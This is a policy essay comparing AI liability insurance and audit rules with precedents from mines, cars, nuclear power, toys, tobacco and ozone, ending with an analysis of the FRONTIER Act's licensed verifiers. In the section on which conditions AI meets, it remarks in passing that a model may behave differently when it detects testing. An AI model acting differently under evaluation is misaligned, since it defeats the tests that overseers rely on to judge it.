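Mine operators paid by the ton, so a miner who stopped to prop up the roof lost income. Before workers' compensation, a miner hurt through his own carelessness would probably have received nothing. Workers' compensation paid him anyway, so he had less to lose by taking the risk. Employers found it cheaper to pay the extra claims than to hire enough supervisors to prevent the accidents.

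Insurers and state funds inspected mines or reviewed their accident records, and gave safer mines lower premiums. Mining companies responded with first-aid teams and safety training. These efforts were not enough, because the greatest danger was in places they seldom supervised.

Trout gives insurers' inspectors and engineers much of the credit for a 50 per cent fall in workplace injury rates between 1926 and 1945. They probably helped, but employers were also replacing old machinery during those years, and most states had passed their workers' compensation laws more than a decade earlier. Chelius's comparison of states is stronger evidence that the laws made factories safer, though it can't separate the effect of insurers from the effect of making employers pay for injuries.

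### Motor insurance

Insurers mostly opposed compulsory motor insurance in the 1920s. They feared that states that required it would also control prices and make insurers accept bad drivers. After Massachusetts introduced the requirement, no other state followed until New York in the 1950s. Reformers mainly wanted injured people to be compensated, but some also hoped to prevent accidents.

Many more states adopted compulsory car insurance from 1970 onwards. In *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities* (2003; journal version 2004), Cohen and Dehejia used these changes to test whether insurance makes drivers less careful. They looked at people who bought insurance because their state began to require it, since insured and uninsured drivers may differ in other ways that would make a simple comparison misleading.

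The study covered all fifty states and the District of Columbia from 1970 to 1998. Its main tests of compulsory insurance excluded states and years with no-fault rules, which limit drivers' right to sue one another. Compulsory insurance reduced the share of uninsured drivers by 2.4 percentage points, from a base of 12.9 per cent. Each one-point fall in that share led to about 2 per cent more road deaths. Multiplying the two figures suggests that a typical law raised deaths by roughly 5 per cent.

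But when Cohen and Dehejia measured the laws' effect on deaths directly, they found no statistically significant change. Deaths fell slightly in their main comparison and rose slightly in a shorter period around each law's passage. One possible reason for the unclear result is that people who stayed uninsured drove more carefully because they were now breaking the law. The study is therefore better evidence that insurance makes some drivers careless than that compulsory insurance raises deaths overall. An earlier study by Derrig and colleagues also found no significant effect on deaths.

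Most later research also suggests that insurance makes drivers less careful. *On the Road Again* examined 48 states between 1982 and 2006, ten of which had raised the minimum cover that drivers must buy. A 10 per cent higher minimum was associated with about 1 per cent more deaths. Of the studies it reviews from other countries, one found no significant effect in France, though a later French study found that insurance made drivers with less than 15 years' experience less careful.

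Pricing can reduce the problem. Quebec had fewer collisions and traffic violations after its insurers began basing premiums on each driver's record. Data from a large Portuguese insurer suggested that making drivers pay 20 per cent of each claim themselves would prevent about 1,500 accidents a year. These findings don't weaken the main reason for compulsory insurance, which is to pay victims whom an uninsured driver could not afford to compensate.

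### Nuclear power

Congress opened nuclear power to private companies in 1954. Two years later, according to Time, American industry had committed more than $150 million to five plants but had not begun building any private one, mainly because it lacked liability insurance. A vice president of General Electric, which made reactors, told Congress that liability was the industry's "gravest problem".

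Private insurers formed pools to share the risk and covered their first nuclear reactor in March 1957, but they could offer only $60 million per accident. In September Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which made reactor operators buy as much liability insurance as the private market would sell. The government promised another $500 million, according to a White House memo in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library, and the act limited total liability to $560 million per accident.

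The Price-Anderson Act made insurers part of the nuclear industry's financing, but its cap on liability was worth more to the companies that had asked for help. General Electric did not have to buy the insurance, because reactor owners took on the liability. The consumer advocate Ralph Nader later objected that this arrangement protected giants such as General Electric as well as small suppliers.

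The government also sold its guarantee cheaply, charging the owner of a large reactor about $90,000 a year for $500 million of protection. At that price, the government would break even only if an accident used up the full amount no more than once in about 5,500 years of a reactor's operation. Congress later phased out the guarantee and made reactor owners cover one another's accidents instead.

The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) describes the current arrangement, which Congress has extended to 2065. Each site must carry $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more than that, the owner of every large reactor in the country must contribute up to $158 million per reactor, plus a possible 5 per cent surcharge. With 95 reactors, the total comes to about $16.3 billion. The industry's liability is capped at that amount, and Congress would decide whether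 to provide more.

No American accident has come close to that limit. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. They had money available for families by the time the governor recommended that pregnant women and young children leave the area. The scheme has worked well for a moderate accident, but no very large accident has tested it.

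The insurers' pool, now called American Nuclear Insurers, charged an average of about $1.1 million for a site with one reactor in 2025. That is 0.2 per cent of the $500 million limit, compared with the 6 to 10 per cent that insurers suggested to Trout for AI. Nuclear insurers have had nearly seventy years to learn what to charge. But even in the 1970s, when they had little data, they estimated the chance of a serious incident at about one in 400 for each year a reactor ran. Trout says this was roughly right, while the government's estimate of one in 20,000 was far too low.

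He adds that insurers inspect plants, rate their safety and help accredit operators, and he gives them much of the credit for a more than tenfold fall in critical safety incidents. It's hard to tell how much of that credit they deserve, because federal regulators also tightened their rules after Three Mile Island, and the industry set up its own inspection body to stop one careless operator from ruining the others.

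The accident also led regulators to make property insurance compulsory. Cleaning up the damaged reactor cost about $1 billion, far more than the public's claims. Each site must now carry at least $1.06 billion of cover to pay for stabilising and decontaminating a reactor after an accident. The only seller is Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual, so its members have good reason to inspect one another. The insurance does not cover harm to the plant's neighbours.

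### Does the nuclear cap weaken care?

Critics call the cap on nuclear liability a subsidy because it spares the industry part of the cost of its worst accidents. The 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan caused more than $90 billion of damage to the public. The Congressional Research Service calculates that the cap for a similar American accident involving three reactors would be $47.8 billion, so victims or taxpayers might have to bear almost half the cost.

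Economists disagree about what the cap is worth. *Subsidy to Nuclear Power Through Price-Anderson Liability Limit* (Dubin and Rothwell, 1990) put the subsidy at $60 million per reactor each year before 1982. A 1998 reply with the same title argued that Dubin and Rothwell had misread the insurance contracts and overstated the subsidy by four to ten times. Even then, the subsidy would be a substantial $6 million to $15 million per reactor each year.

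A subsidy doesn't necessarily make operators careless, since an operator could still lose a reactor worth billions. Legal Planet's *Risk, Subsidies, and the Future of Nuclear Power in the U.S* (2016) goes too far in arguing that sharing the cost among all operators leaves none of them with a financial reason to consider the particular hazards of its own plant. The argument is much stronger for harm to the public, because after a disaster the owner of a single reactor would contribute at most about $166 million to the fund, or 1 per cent of it, and others would pay the rest.

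In *Preparing for the Improbable* (1987), Dubin and Rothwell found that requiring larger contributions from reactor owners after an accident increased their incentive to install safety systems. However, a committee that reviewed reactor proposals told Congress in a 1965 letter, published by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, that it had seen no evidence of the Price-Anderson Act making utilities careless. The committee was judging plans for reactors fourteen years before Three Mile Island, though, so it could not have seen much of how operators behaved in the long run.

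Regulation makes the effect of the liability cap harder to isolate. The economist Anthony Heyes observes in *Determining the Price of Price-Anderson* that the United States has managed nuclear risk mainly through regulation, while the Price-Anderson Act has largely removed individual operators' liability for damage outside the plant. A good safety record under that system is weak evidence that insurance alone would be enough.

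### Which conditions AI meets

Insurers did most for safety where their inspectors could find a danger and someone could remove it cheaply. Frequent accidents gave insurers information, but that was not always enough to improve safety. Motor insurers, for example, have many claims to study but traditionally could not watch their customers drive.

| Condition | Boilers | Factories and mines | Cars | Nuclear power | Frontier AI |
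|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent losses that insurers can measure | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, for disasters | For everyday failures, but not for catastrophes |
| A specialist or mutual insurer | Yes | In some states | Seldom | Yes, a pool and a mutual | Only start-ups offering small policies |
| Inspections that reach the danger | Yes | Often in factories, seldom in mines | No | Yes | Only where developers agree to them |
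| No cap that removes the reason to take care | Owners could still lose their buildings | Employers had more reason, workers had less | Weakened for some drivers | Weakened for harm to the public | No general legal cap, but bankruptcy has a similar effect |

AI catastrophes are too rare for insurers to learn from claims, but Trout points out that testing a live AI system is much cheaper than stress-testing a live reactor. This is an advantage, although a model may behave differently if it detects that it is being tested.

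A developer that runs a model on its own computers is like a factory owner. It can add a safeguard for every user at once, and an insurer can check that the safeguard works. Once people download the model, the developer is more like a mine owner, because it has little control over how the model is used and users may remove its safeguards. An insurer could still discourage the developer from releasing its next model for download by charging it more, but inspecting the developer would not make the copies already released safer.

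Inspection is the easiest of the missing conditions to meet. A few outside evaluators already work inside frontier companies, and a law could give insurers similar access. Competition could weaken those inspections, as it did in cyber insurance. The nuclear industry avoids this with a single liability pool and a single property mutual. Trout notes that American law already exempts insurers from many antitrust rules, so AI developers could form a mutual without a new law, though the mutual could not arbitrarily exclude a competitor.

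A developer that asks for compulsory insurance may also ask for a limit on its liability, as the nuclear industry did. Legislators can make that limit less harmful by requiring careless developers to pay more, both in yearly premiums and after an accident. Under the Price-Anderson Act, by contrast, owners of safe and dangerous reactors face the same maximum payment for a disaster at someone else's reactor.

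Nuclear accidents are the closest match for the AI catastrophes that worry legislators, because they are very rare, few operators could cause them, and ordinary insurance policies exclude them. But Congress never left reactor safety to insurers. A reactor needs a license from a federal agency to run, and the agency can order it to shut down. No American agency has comparable power over frontier models.

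## Working out who is shut out

An honest, useful audit can still protect the largest companies if their competitors cannot afford it. Customers may then pay higher prices and have fewer products to choose from. To tell whether a rule will do this, a legislator needs to know what it costs a small company, which products it exempts, who owns the technology it requires and who may check compliance.

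### How a rule favours established firms

Many compliance costs are fixed, meaning they don't grow in line with sales. An auditor has to read a developer's safety framework, interview its staff and test its models whether it has a thousand customers or a hundred million. A large company spreads that bill over more revenue, so the same audit adds less to its prices.

A rule can also exempt products already on sale. Legislators often have a fair reason for this, because companies invested in those products under the old rules. But a new product then has to pass a test that existing products don't, even if it is safer.

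A patent has a similar effect when only one company's invention can meet the standard. The owner can refuse to license the invention or charge competitors for every unit they sell, and competitors who cannot get a license have to leave the market.

Limits on who may audit can also raise costs. If few auditors qualify, they can charge more, which hurts small companies most. A company allowed to check its own products avoids auditors' fees.

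### The same audit bill for three developers

Suppose a yearly audit costs any developer $5 million, including its own staff's time. The table uses invented figures to compare three ways of paying for it.

| Developer | Annual revenue | Everyone pays $5m | Only developers above $500m pay | Everyone pays an equal share of revenue into a common fund |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | $20bn | 0.025% | 0.025% | 0.07% ($14.6m) |
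| Middling | $600m | 0.8% | 0.8% | 0.07% ($0.4m) |
| New | $20m | 25% | Nothing | 0.07% ($15,000) |

If every developer has to pay for the audit, the new developer probably closes or never starts. A revenue threshold of $500 million, like the one in Illinois, removes that barrier but creates a smaller one at the threshold. Suppose a developer earns $490 million and keeps 5 per cent of it, or $24.5 million, as profit. If its revenue grows to $510 million, its profit before the audit rises by $1 million, but it now owes $5 million for the audit. Its revenue would have to reach about $590 million for it to make as much profit as it did at $490 million.

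A developer that doubles its revenue every year would grow by that much in about three months, so the threshold would hardly slow it down. One growing by 5 per cent a year would need almost four years, and might prefer to stay small.

The threshold also leaves the new developer unaudited, however dangerous its model is. A common fund would pay for all three audits without shutting anyone out. The large developer would pay $14.6 million instead of $5 million, mostly to audit its competitors. A large developer that supports such a fund is not using the audit bill to hold back smaller ones.

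### What Sarbanes-Oxley cost small companies

American accounting rules show both effects. After the frauds at Enron and WorldCom, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Section 404 requires a public company's managers to assess its internal financial controls, and requires its outside auditor to report on them.

In 2006, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that companies worth more than $1 billion had paid a median of 13 cents in audit fees for every $100 of revenue in 2004. The median for companies worth $75 million or less that had already complied with section 404 was $1.14, almost nine times as much.

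The Securities and Exchange Commission repeatedly postponed the requirement for an auditor's report for companies with less than $75 million of shares in public hands, and Congress permanently exempted them in 2010. Some companies seem to have stayed small to avoid the requirement. The accounting researchers Feng Gao, Joanna Wu and Jerold Zimmerman found that companies near the limit invested less and paid more cash to shareholders than companies that already had to comply.

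The exemption may also have harmed investors. In 2013 the Government Accountability Office reported that exempt companies corrected their published accounts more often than companies whose auditors checked their controls. Small companies differ from large ones in other ways, so the missing check may not explain the whole difference. Still, a legislator who exempts small firms should expect to give up some of the protection.

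### Mattel's own laboratories

In 2007 Mattel, the largest American toymaker, and its subsidiary Fisher-Price issued six recalls involving more than 2 million toys, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Third-party safety tests not required for Mattel*. Several dozen other companies recalled toys that year, many because of lead. In September 2007 the Toy Industry Association backed mandatory federal testing, according to Consumer Reports. The industry needed to regain parents' trust, and a rule that applied to every company would help.

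Congress passed the Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act in August 2008. It set strict limits on lead and on phthalates, chemicals that soften plastic, and required companies to have children's products tested by an independent laboratory. But a company could use its own laboratory if the Consumer Product Safety Commission agreed that managers could not influence the results. Mattel spent $1 million lobbying for that provision, according to *Plastic Politics*, an article in *Reason*, a magazine that generally opposes regulation.

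The commission approved seven Mattel laboratories in August 2009, the first to qualify, according to the Center for Environmental Health's *Third-Party Safety Tests Not Required by Mattel*. It later approved two more after finding that they would protect consumers at least as well as an outside laboratory, the San Mateo Daily Journal reported. Mattel argued, perhaps correctly, that having testers a few feet from its production lines let it test more than any other toymaker. Other companies could apply for the same treatment, but only those big enough to run a laboratory could use the provision, much as only a large developer could set up its own insurer.

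Small toymakers had no such option. Nord (2012), a commissioner who opposed the detailed testing rule, quoted the commission's staff in a statement to Congress, *Saving lives and reducing injuries wisely*. The staff estimated that a hypothetical small manufacturer would spend 11.7 per cent of its revenue on tests, while a typical company kept about 5 per cent as profit. They also warned that the rule could keep new firms out of the market.

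Nord attached a trade group's list of 46 shops and other small businesses that had closed or changed because of the law. The list is weak evidence, since the group opposed the testing costs and some of the businesses might have failed anyway in the recession. CPSC's 2021 staff review, *Regulatory Flexibility Act Review of Testing and Labeling Regulations*, provides better evidence. One importer faced $2,350 in testing costs for a handmade German doll and decided it was not worth selling. Several companies told the commission that small makers of custom cribs had left the market because each new structural design needed its own tests.

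In August 2011, Congress allowed very small manufacturers to skip some of the outside tests if they register, and about 2,300 were registered in 2019. For 2026, a company qualifies only if it earned no more than $1,480,296 in the previous year and makes no more than about 7,500 units of the product, according to CPSC guidance. Many companies that are small by the government's usual definition earn too much to qualify. Even companies that qualify must still get outside tests for pacifiers and for small parts that a baby might swallow.

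A different change helped some of those companies more. The commission let manufacturers rely on tests of the parts and paints they bought, and dropped lead tests for materials, such as wood, that don't contain dangerous amounts of lead. A maker of about 1,000 wooden products had expected each round of testing to cost $1 million. Testing components instead of finished toys cut that to about $50,000 under the same safety limits, so most of the original cost would have added no safety.

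In the 2021 review, one trade association said that further changes to the rules to help small businesses were "not warranted". Some shops also continued to demand their own tests, which the commission had no power to stop, and a legal exemption is worth less to a small company if its customers insist on the test anyway.

Toys seem to have become safer. CPSC's *Global System of Toy Safety Works to Keep Kids Safe* reports 172 toy recalls in the 2008 fiscal year, 19 of them for lead, and 31 in 2013, none for lead. The detailed rule on repeat testing took effect only in February 2013, so it can't explain most of the fall. Stricter lead limits, earlier outside tests and inspections at ports probably contributed more. The toy law appears to have reduced a real danger but cost small makers more than it needed to.

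### Philip Morris and the products already on sale

Philip Morris, the leading American cigarette company, fought regulation by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) all the way to the Supreme Court, but in February 2000 it began to ask for regulation. According to Barker (2009), in *Thank You for Regulating*, its lobbyists met congressional staff and helped write bills. Barker adds that the company publicly criticised two early bills while privately building support for them, so that it would not seem to be dictating terms.

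*Philip Morris Affirms Support of FDA Measures*, in Convenience Store News, lists the company's public reasons for its support, including national manufacturing standards and action against counterfeit cigarettes. Competitors suspected another reason, and *Signed Sealed Delivered*, in Tobacco Journal International, reports that they feared the law would cement Philip Morris's lead.

A clause in the law passed in June 2009 supports their suspicion. Glantz, Barnes and Eubanks (2009) explain in *Compromise or Capitulation* that tobacco products on sale by 15 February 2007 did not need the FDA's approval to stay on the market. A company can also sell a new version of an old product if it shows that the two are substantially equivalent. According to *Bridging approaches to facilitate innovation*, this easier path is closed to heated tobacco products introduced after the cut-off date. Marlboro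 could therefore stay in the shops, while a company with a new kind of product has to satisfy the FDA before selling it.

New products might attract teenagers, so there is a public reason to check them. But the exempt old products were cigarettes, which kill more Americans than any other tobacco product, so the exemption protected both Philip Morris's main business and the main source of the harm. When the FDA later applied the law to e-cigarettes, small companies struggled to get approval. By the end of 2024 the agency had authorised 34 e-cigarette products from three brands, all of which by then belonged to large tobacco companies, including Altria, the parent of Philip Morris USA.

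The law also gave health campaigners things they had wanted for years, such as limits on marketing to young people, larger warnings and a ban on most flavours, though not menthol. A spokesman for the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids conceded to Investor's Business Daily that the law might strengthen Philip Morris, but said the aim was to shrink the whole market, whatever happened to one company's share. This is the right way to judge a health law, and it justifies accepting Philip Morris's gain from the marketing limits, but not its gain from the exemption for old cigarettes, which did nothing to shrink the market.

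In 2000 Philip Morris's chief lobbyist promised to try to kill any bill that failed to protect the company from damages claims under state law. The final act did not restrict those claims, and Philip Morris supported it anyway, so health groups might have been able to remove other clauses too. Glantz and colleagues argue that the main terms dated from an earlier and less favourable Congress, and that campaigners did not reopen them after the 2008 election.

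### SawStop's brake

SawStop makes table saws whose blades carry a small electrical signal. When skin touches the blade, the signal changes and a brake stops the blade within a few milliseconds. In 2003 the company's founders, who had patented their version of this technology, asked the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) to require this kind of protection on all new table saws.

The commission began work on a rule in 2011 and proposed one in 2017, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2025). Under the proposal, a saw could cut no more than 3.5 millimetres into a test probe moving towards the spinning blade at one metre per second. The proposal did not name SawStop's brake, so in principle any company could meet the standard in its own way. But SawStop's patents covered so many ways of meeting it that a competitor might need SawStop's permission. Bosch had built a rival system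 and lost a patent case over it.

In February 2024 SawStop promised, in an announcement in Industry Today, to give up a key patent once the rule took effect. Two sceptical commissioners pointed out that the company owned more than 100 patents (*Statement of Commissioners Peter A. Feldman and Douglas Dziak*, 2024). SawStop's chief executive had told the commission that the company was "not a gatekeeper". In May SawStop sued a competitor, Felder, over three other patents. The commission's staff had identified Felder's safety system as a possible alternative to SawStop's.

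SawStop was entitled to defend its inventions, and a court might have found that Felder had copied them. But the lawsuit showed that competitors might be unable to comply with the rule despite the pledge. Before adopting the rule, the commission could have asked SawStop to license, at a stated price, every patent a competitor needed. SawStop would then have earned money from its inventions without deciding who could sell a saw.

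The commission withdrew the proposal on 29 September 2025, so no federal rule requires the technology. To require it, the commission would have to issue a new proposal. Morrison Foerster's *CPSC Declares a Regulatory “Turning Point”* reports that Feldman, by then the chairman, gave general reasons, including unnecessary costs and reduced competition, for withdrawing this and several other rules.

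The competition argument had been weakening. ToolGuyd's *Table Saws Might Still Require SawStop-Like Safety Tech* (2023) notes that the patents Bosch had infringed had already expired, and Woodworking Network's *CPSC drops plan to require table saw safety devices* describes saws from Altendorf and Felder that use cameras or sensors to detect a hand near the blade. Waiting for patents to expire is the easiest way to avoid a monopoly, but people lose fingers in the meantime.

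### DuPont and the ozone layer

DuPont's support for phasing out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) is the hardest case for anyone who distrusts these requests. DuPont was the world's largest producer of these chemicals, which were once common in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. After scientists warned in 1974 that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which blocks harmful sunlight, the company resisted limits for more than a decade.

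In 1986 DuPont said it would support an international limit on CFCs. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 committed governments to halving CFC production by the end of the century. In 1988, after a scientific panel linked the chemicals to ozone loss, DuPont promised to stop making them, and in 1990 governments agreed to phase them out completely.

DuPont stood to gain from this. CFCs were cheap and many companies made them, while the substitutes were harder to develop and sold for much more. Limits on production also raised the price of the remaining CFCs. Yet the treaty worked: a United Nations assessment in 2022 found that countries had phased out almost 99 per cent of the substances it banned, and that ozone over most of the world should return to its 1980 level by about 2040. Someone in 1986 could have correctly suspected DuPont's motives and still been wrong to oppose the treaty.

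DuPont could profit only by giving up the product that did the harm. The treaty limited the chemicals themselves and gave DuPont's existing CFCs no permanent exemption like the one for cigarettes already on sale in 2007. It did not require anyone to buy DuPont's substitutes, and ICI, a British competitor, began making the most important substitute at about the same time as DuPont. Governments could count what a small number of factories produced, scientists could measure the chemicals in the air, and negotiators tightened the limits as evidence of harm grew.

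Governments also reduced the unfairness. They gave poorer countries ten more years to change over and a fund to help them do it. The United States taxed CFCs from 1990, which took back some of the extra profit producers made from the shortage.

The result was imperfect because the main substitutes turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases. In 2016 governments agreed to cut those too, with the support of Chemours, which had taken over DuPont's refrigerant business and was selling the next replacement.

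### The charge against AI developers

Critics have long accused leading AI developers of wanting rules to hold back competitors. In October 2023 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of trying to bring about regulatory capture. Two years later David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, made a similar accusation against Anthropic. Both had a stake in the debate. Meta released open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and feared rules against such models. Sacks was a technology investor and opposed state regulation of AI.

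Amodei answered Sacks by pointing out that SB 53, the California law Anthropic had supported, exempted companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue from its main duties. He added that Anthropic had no reason to harm start-ups because they were among its most important customers.

This is a good answer for small start-ups, but the rivals most likely to overtake Anthropic are not small. Because Anthropic's own framework also counts research spending, a well-funded newcomer might have to comply before it had many customers. A $5 million audit would still not stop it, since that is 0.5 per cent of a $1 billion research budget.

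A newcomer has more to fear from delay. If it must wait for an evaluator's approval while older models stay on sale, it faces the same problem as a company with a new tobacco product. Amodei's proposal partly avoids this problem, because the government's power to reverse a release could also apply to Anthropic's existing models. A legislator can check a bill for this problem by asking whether it covers models already in use, and how soon.

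Open-weight developers have a stronger complaint. They cannot recall copies that people have downloaded, so any law that relies on reversing releases is harder for them to satisfy. But this is also a safety reason to treat open models differently, so a law that burdens these models is not necessarily meant to eliminate them.

The wording of a rule can still be broader than the danger requires. Early versions of SB 1047, a California bill on frontier AI that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, seemed to require developers to be able to shut down every copy of a model. This worried open-weight developers, who could not meet such a requirement. Legislators later limited it to copies the developer controlled and left the bill's safety tests in place.

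Developers have asked for rules that would restrict some competitors and spare others. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked Congress for an agency that would license the most capable models. Licensing directly controls who can enter a market, but Altman also said that the rules should not burden small companies. In March 2025, two months after the Chinese developer DeepSeek released a strong open-weight model, OpenAI called for restrictions on Chinese models. The government might have good security reasons to agree, but the restrictions would also have removed a cheap competitor to OpenAI.

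OpenAI's record looks more like that of a company choosing between particular rules than of one pursuing barriers wherever it can. It opposed SB 1047, which would have required yearly outside audits for developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train. A company looking for any rule that would burden its rivals might have supported the bill. OpenAI also released its own open-weight models in August 2025.

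Nobody has measured whether compulsory audits shut out AI developers, because the Illinois audits don't start until 2028. Illinois could make the effect easier to measure by requiring developers to report what they pay for an audit, how many staff hours it takes and how long they wait for an auditor. After a few years, legislators could compare these figures with the revenue of the smaller companies that had to be audited.

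### Too few auditors

A shortage of auditors could shut out a developer that has plenty of money. Suppose the law requires an audit within six months, and only five organisations can do one. If the established developers have already hired all five, a newcomer may be unable to comply at any price. The established developers might not intend this, since long contracts with good evaluators are also a sensible way to take safety seriously.

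Toy testing did not have this problem. CPSC reports that it had recognised nearly 250 independent laboratories by 2010. The tests were well defined, and any competent chemist could learn to measure lead in paint. AI evaluations still depend heavily on the skill of the people doing them, so new evaluators will probably appear more slowly.

Having more auditors isn't always better, though. After Sarbanes-Oxley put auditors of public companies under a new regulator, more than 600 small audit firms left that market. The accounting scholars Mark DeFond and Clive Lennox found that the firms that left had tended to do poorer work than those that stayed, and that the departing firms' clients generally got better audits afterwards. A rule may be meant partly to shut out bad auditors. Exclusion becomes harmful when the licence requires something unrelated to the work, such as membership of a particular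 profession, or when so few firms remain that none fears losing business.

A government can reduce the shortage of auditors by requiring audits of only the largest developers at first and adding others as more auditors qualify. It can also excuse a developer that has tried and failed to hire an auditor, or have a public body do the audit. An excuse without a public audit would be easier to abuse, because a developer could claim that every available auditor was unsuitable.

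### Preemption as part of the price

Developers often ask for federal preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject, and it can be worth more to them than an audit costs. In the example above, if five states each required a separate $5 million audit, the mid-sized developer would spend 4.2 per cent of its revenue on audits and the large one about 0.1 per cent. A single national audit would save both of them money, but the smaller one would save a larger share of its revenue. On cost alone, preemption can make entrenchment less likely.

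The public loses the chance that a state will find a better rule. Glantz and colleagues note that while the industry was blocking federal action, states required cigarettes to be less likely to start fires. They could do so only because no federal law stopped them. The 2009 act let states keep that power but took away their control over most other features of tobacco products, while returning much of their control over advertising.

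Whether the exchange is fair depends on what the federal law requires in return. In 2025 some members of Congress wanted to stop states from enforcing AI laws for ten years without replacing those laws with comparable federal duties. Amodei publicly opposed this, and in July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a version of it from a budget bill. In March 2025 OpenAI had proposed that companies cooperate voluntarily with the federal government in return for relief from state laws. By June 2026 it was offering compulsory audits and technical assessments, which is much better for the public.

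However, the industry is not united behind a federal law. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that in June 2026 industry, civil society and labour groups opposed a draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan.

A legislator can judge a preemption clause by listing the state duties it would cancel, such as Illinois's yearly audit, and checking whether the federal bill has an equivalent for each. If Congress overrode only the state audit laws that a federal audit replaced, developers would not pay twice for the same check, and states could still act on dangers the federal law did not cover.

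## A worked example: the FRONTIER Act's licensed verifiers

The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would require the largest AI developers to hire a verifier and require verifiers to be licensed. California's SB 813 lets the state approve verifiers but doesn't require anyone to hire them. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act as H.R. 9925 on 23 July 2026, with two more sponsors from each party.

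In early September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed no action on the bill after its referral to two House committees. *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported that one sponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, wanted a committee to take up the bill that month and add language on containing AI models. On 17 September, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that no AI bill that a committee approved over the summer had reached the House floor. Committees often rewrite bills, so anyone relying on a clause from the July text should check that it is still in the bill.

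### Who must buy, and what

The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) applies to companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It sorts them by revenue and AI spending over the previous three years, counting affiliated companies.

| Tier | Revenue over three years | AI development spending over three years | Main duties |
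|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Any | Publish a report on each new model and report serious safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | More than $50m | At least $1bn | Also register, publish a safety framework and buy a yearly compliance audit |
| Very large | More than $5bn | At least $10bn | Also hire a licensed verifier |

The compliance auditor checks whether a developer has followed its own framework, much as in Illinois. The auditor doesn't need a licence but must have "demonstrated competence", which includes having worked with experts in frontier-model safety.

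The verifier has a harder job, because it must judge whether the framework and safeguards are good enough. The bill's test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. Two honest verifiers could agree on every fact about a model and still reach different conclusions, because they must decide how much benefit, such as medical research or office work, justifies a small chance of such an incident.

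A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would license the verifiers. Each very large developer would choose and hire one. The verifier reports at least every six months, to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time, so the developer can't withhold a bad report from the government. The developer has 14 days to explain what it will do about any faults, and the verifier then has seven days to judge whether the response is adequate. The developer must also publish a summary and a redacted copy of each report. If the verifier learns that an earlier conclusion no longer holds, it must report that within a week.

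A developer that doesn't hire a verifier, or denies its verifier access, faces a fine of up to $1 million a day. Over a year, the fine could reach $365 million, far more than a verifier is likely to charge.

### What changed after June

Obernolte and Trahan had published a longer draft on 4 June to gather comments (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, 2026). The July bill is a stand-alone measure drawn from that draft, according to Baeza Garcia's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (2026).

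The June text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), would have required a frontier developer with more than $500 million in revenue the previous year to have a licensed verifier, which would also have done the compliance audit twice a year. Splitting the two jobs probably leaves licensed verifiers with fewer clients, but it extends the compliance audit to well-funded start-ups below the June revenue threshold.

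The sponsors also gave the government power to issue emergency orders that stop the use of a model. They cut the deadline for reporting serious incidents from 15 days to 72 hours. But they dropped the June draft's protection for employees who report violations. A verifier that sees a developer's files only occasionally may depend on employees to tell it where to look.

The June draft authorised $100 million a year for three years for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which would have licensed the verifiers, and allowed the Center to charge fees to verifiers and large developers. The July bill authorises no money for licensing, and its only fee pays for the register of developers. Unless Congress funded the work separately, the Under Secretary would have to judge some very technical applications with whatever staff the Commerce Department could spare.

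Finally, the June provisions on audits, verifiers and state law would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them. The July versions are permanent. That gives developers and verifiers more certainty, but it removes the deadline for Congress to decide whether the scheme works.

### Who gains

Prospective verifiers gain customers who have to buy their services, a licence that keeps out competitors and, as explained below, protection from most lawsuits. Fathom, which once hoped to certify AI systems under SB 813, welcomed the bill. Fathom argues that licensed verifiers will compete to improve their methods, and that the government can revoke a licence when a verifier's work fails in practice.

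Accounting firms could gain as well. The bill lets a verifier subcontract parts of an assessment to specialists, so a large firm could hold the licence and hire the technical knowledge it lacks. A "lead assessment partner" or equivalent official would sign each report, and accounting firms already have partners. But accountants could enter the compliance audit business more easily, since it needs no licence and resembles the work they already do.

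The bill would give AI developers one national rule by stopping states from imposing new duties on them concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits or incident reports. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names three laws as targets: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. The June draft was much broader and would have overridden any state law specifically regulating the development of AI models. States could still protect children and regulate how businesses use AI, and their attorneys general could sue to enforce the federal duties.

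The exchange is reasonably fair, with two gaps. A developer that earns $600 million a year but has spent less than $1 billion on AI in three years would need an audit in Illinois but not under the federal bill. The override would also start as soon as the bill became law, while developers would have a year to publish their federal frameworks. Some duties could therefore lapse for up to a year without a replacement.

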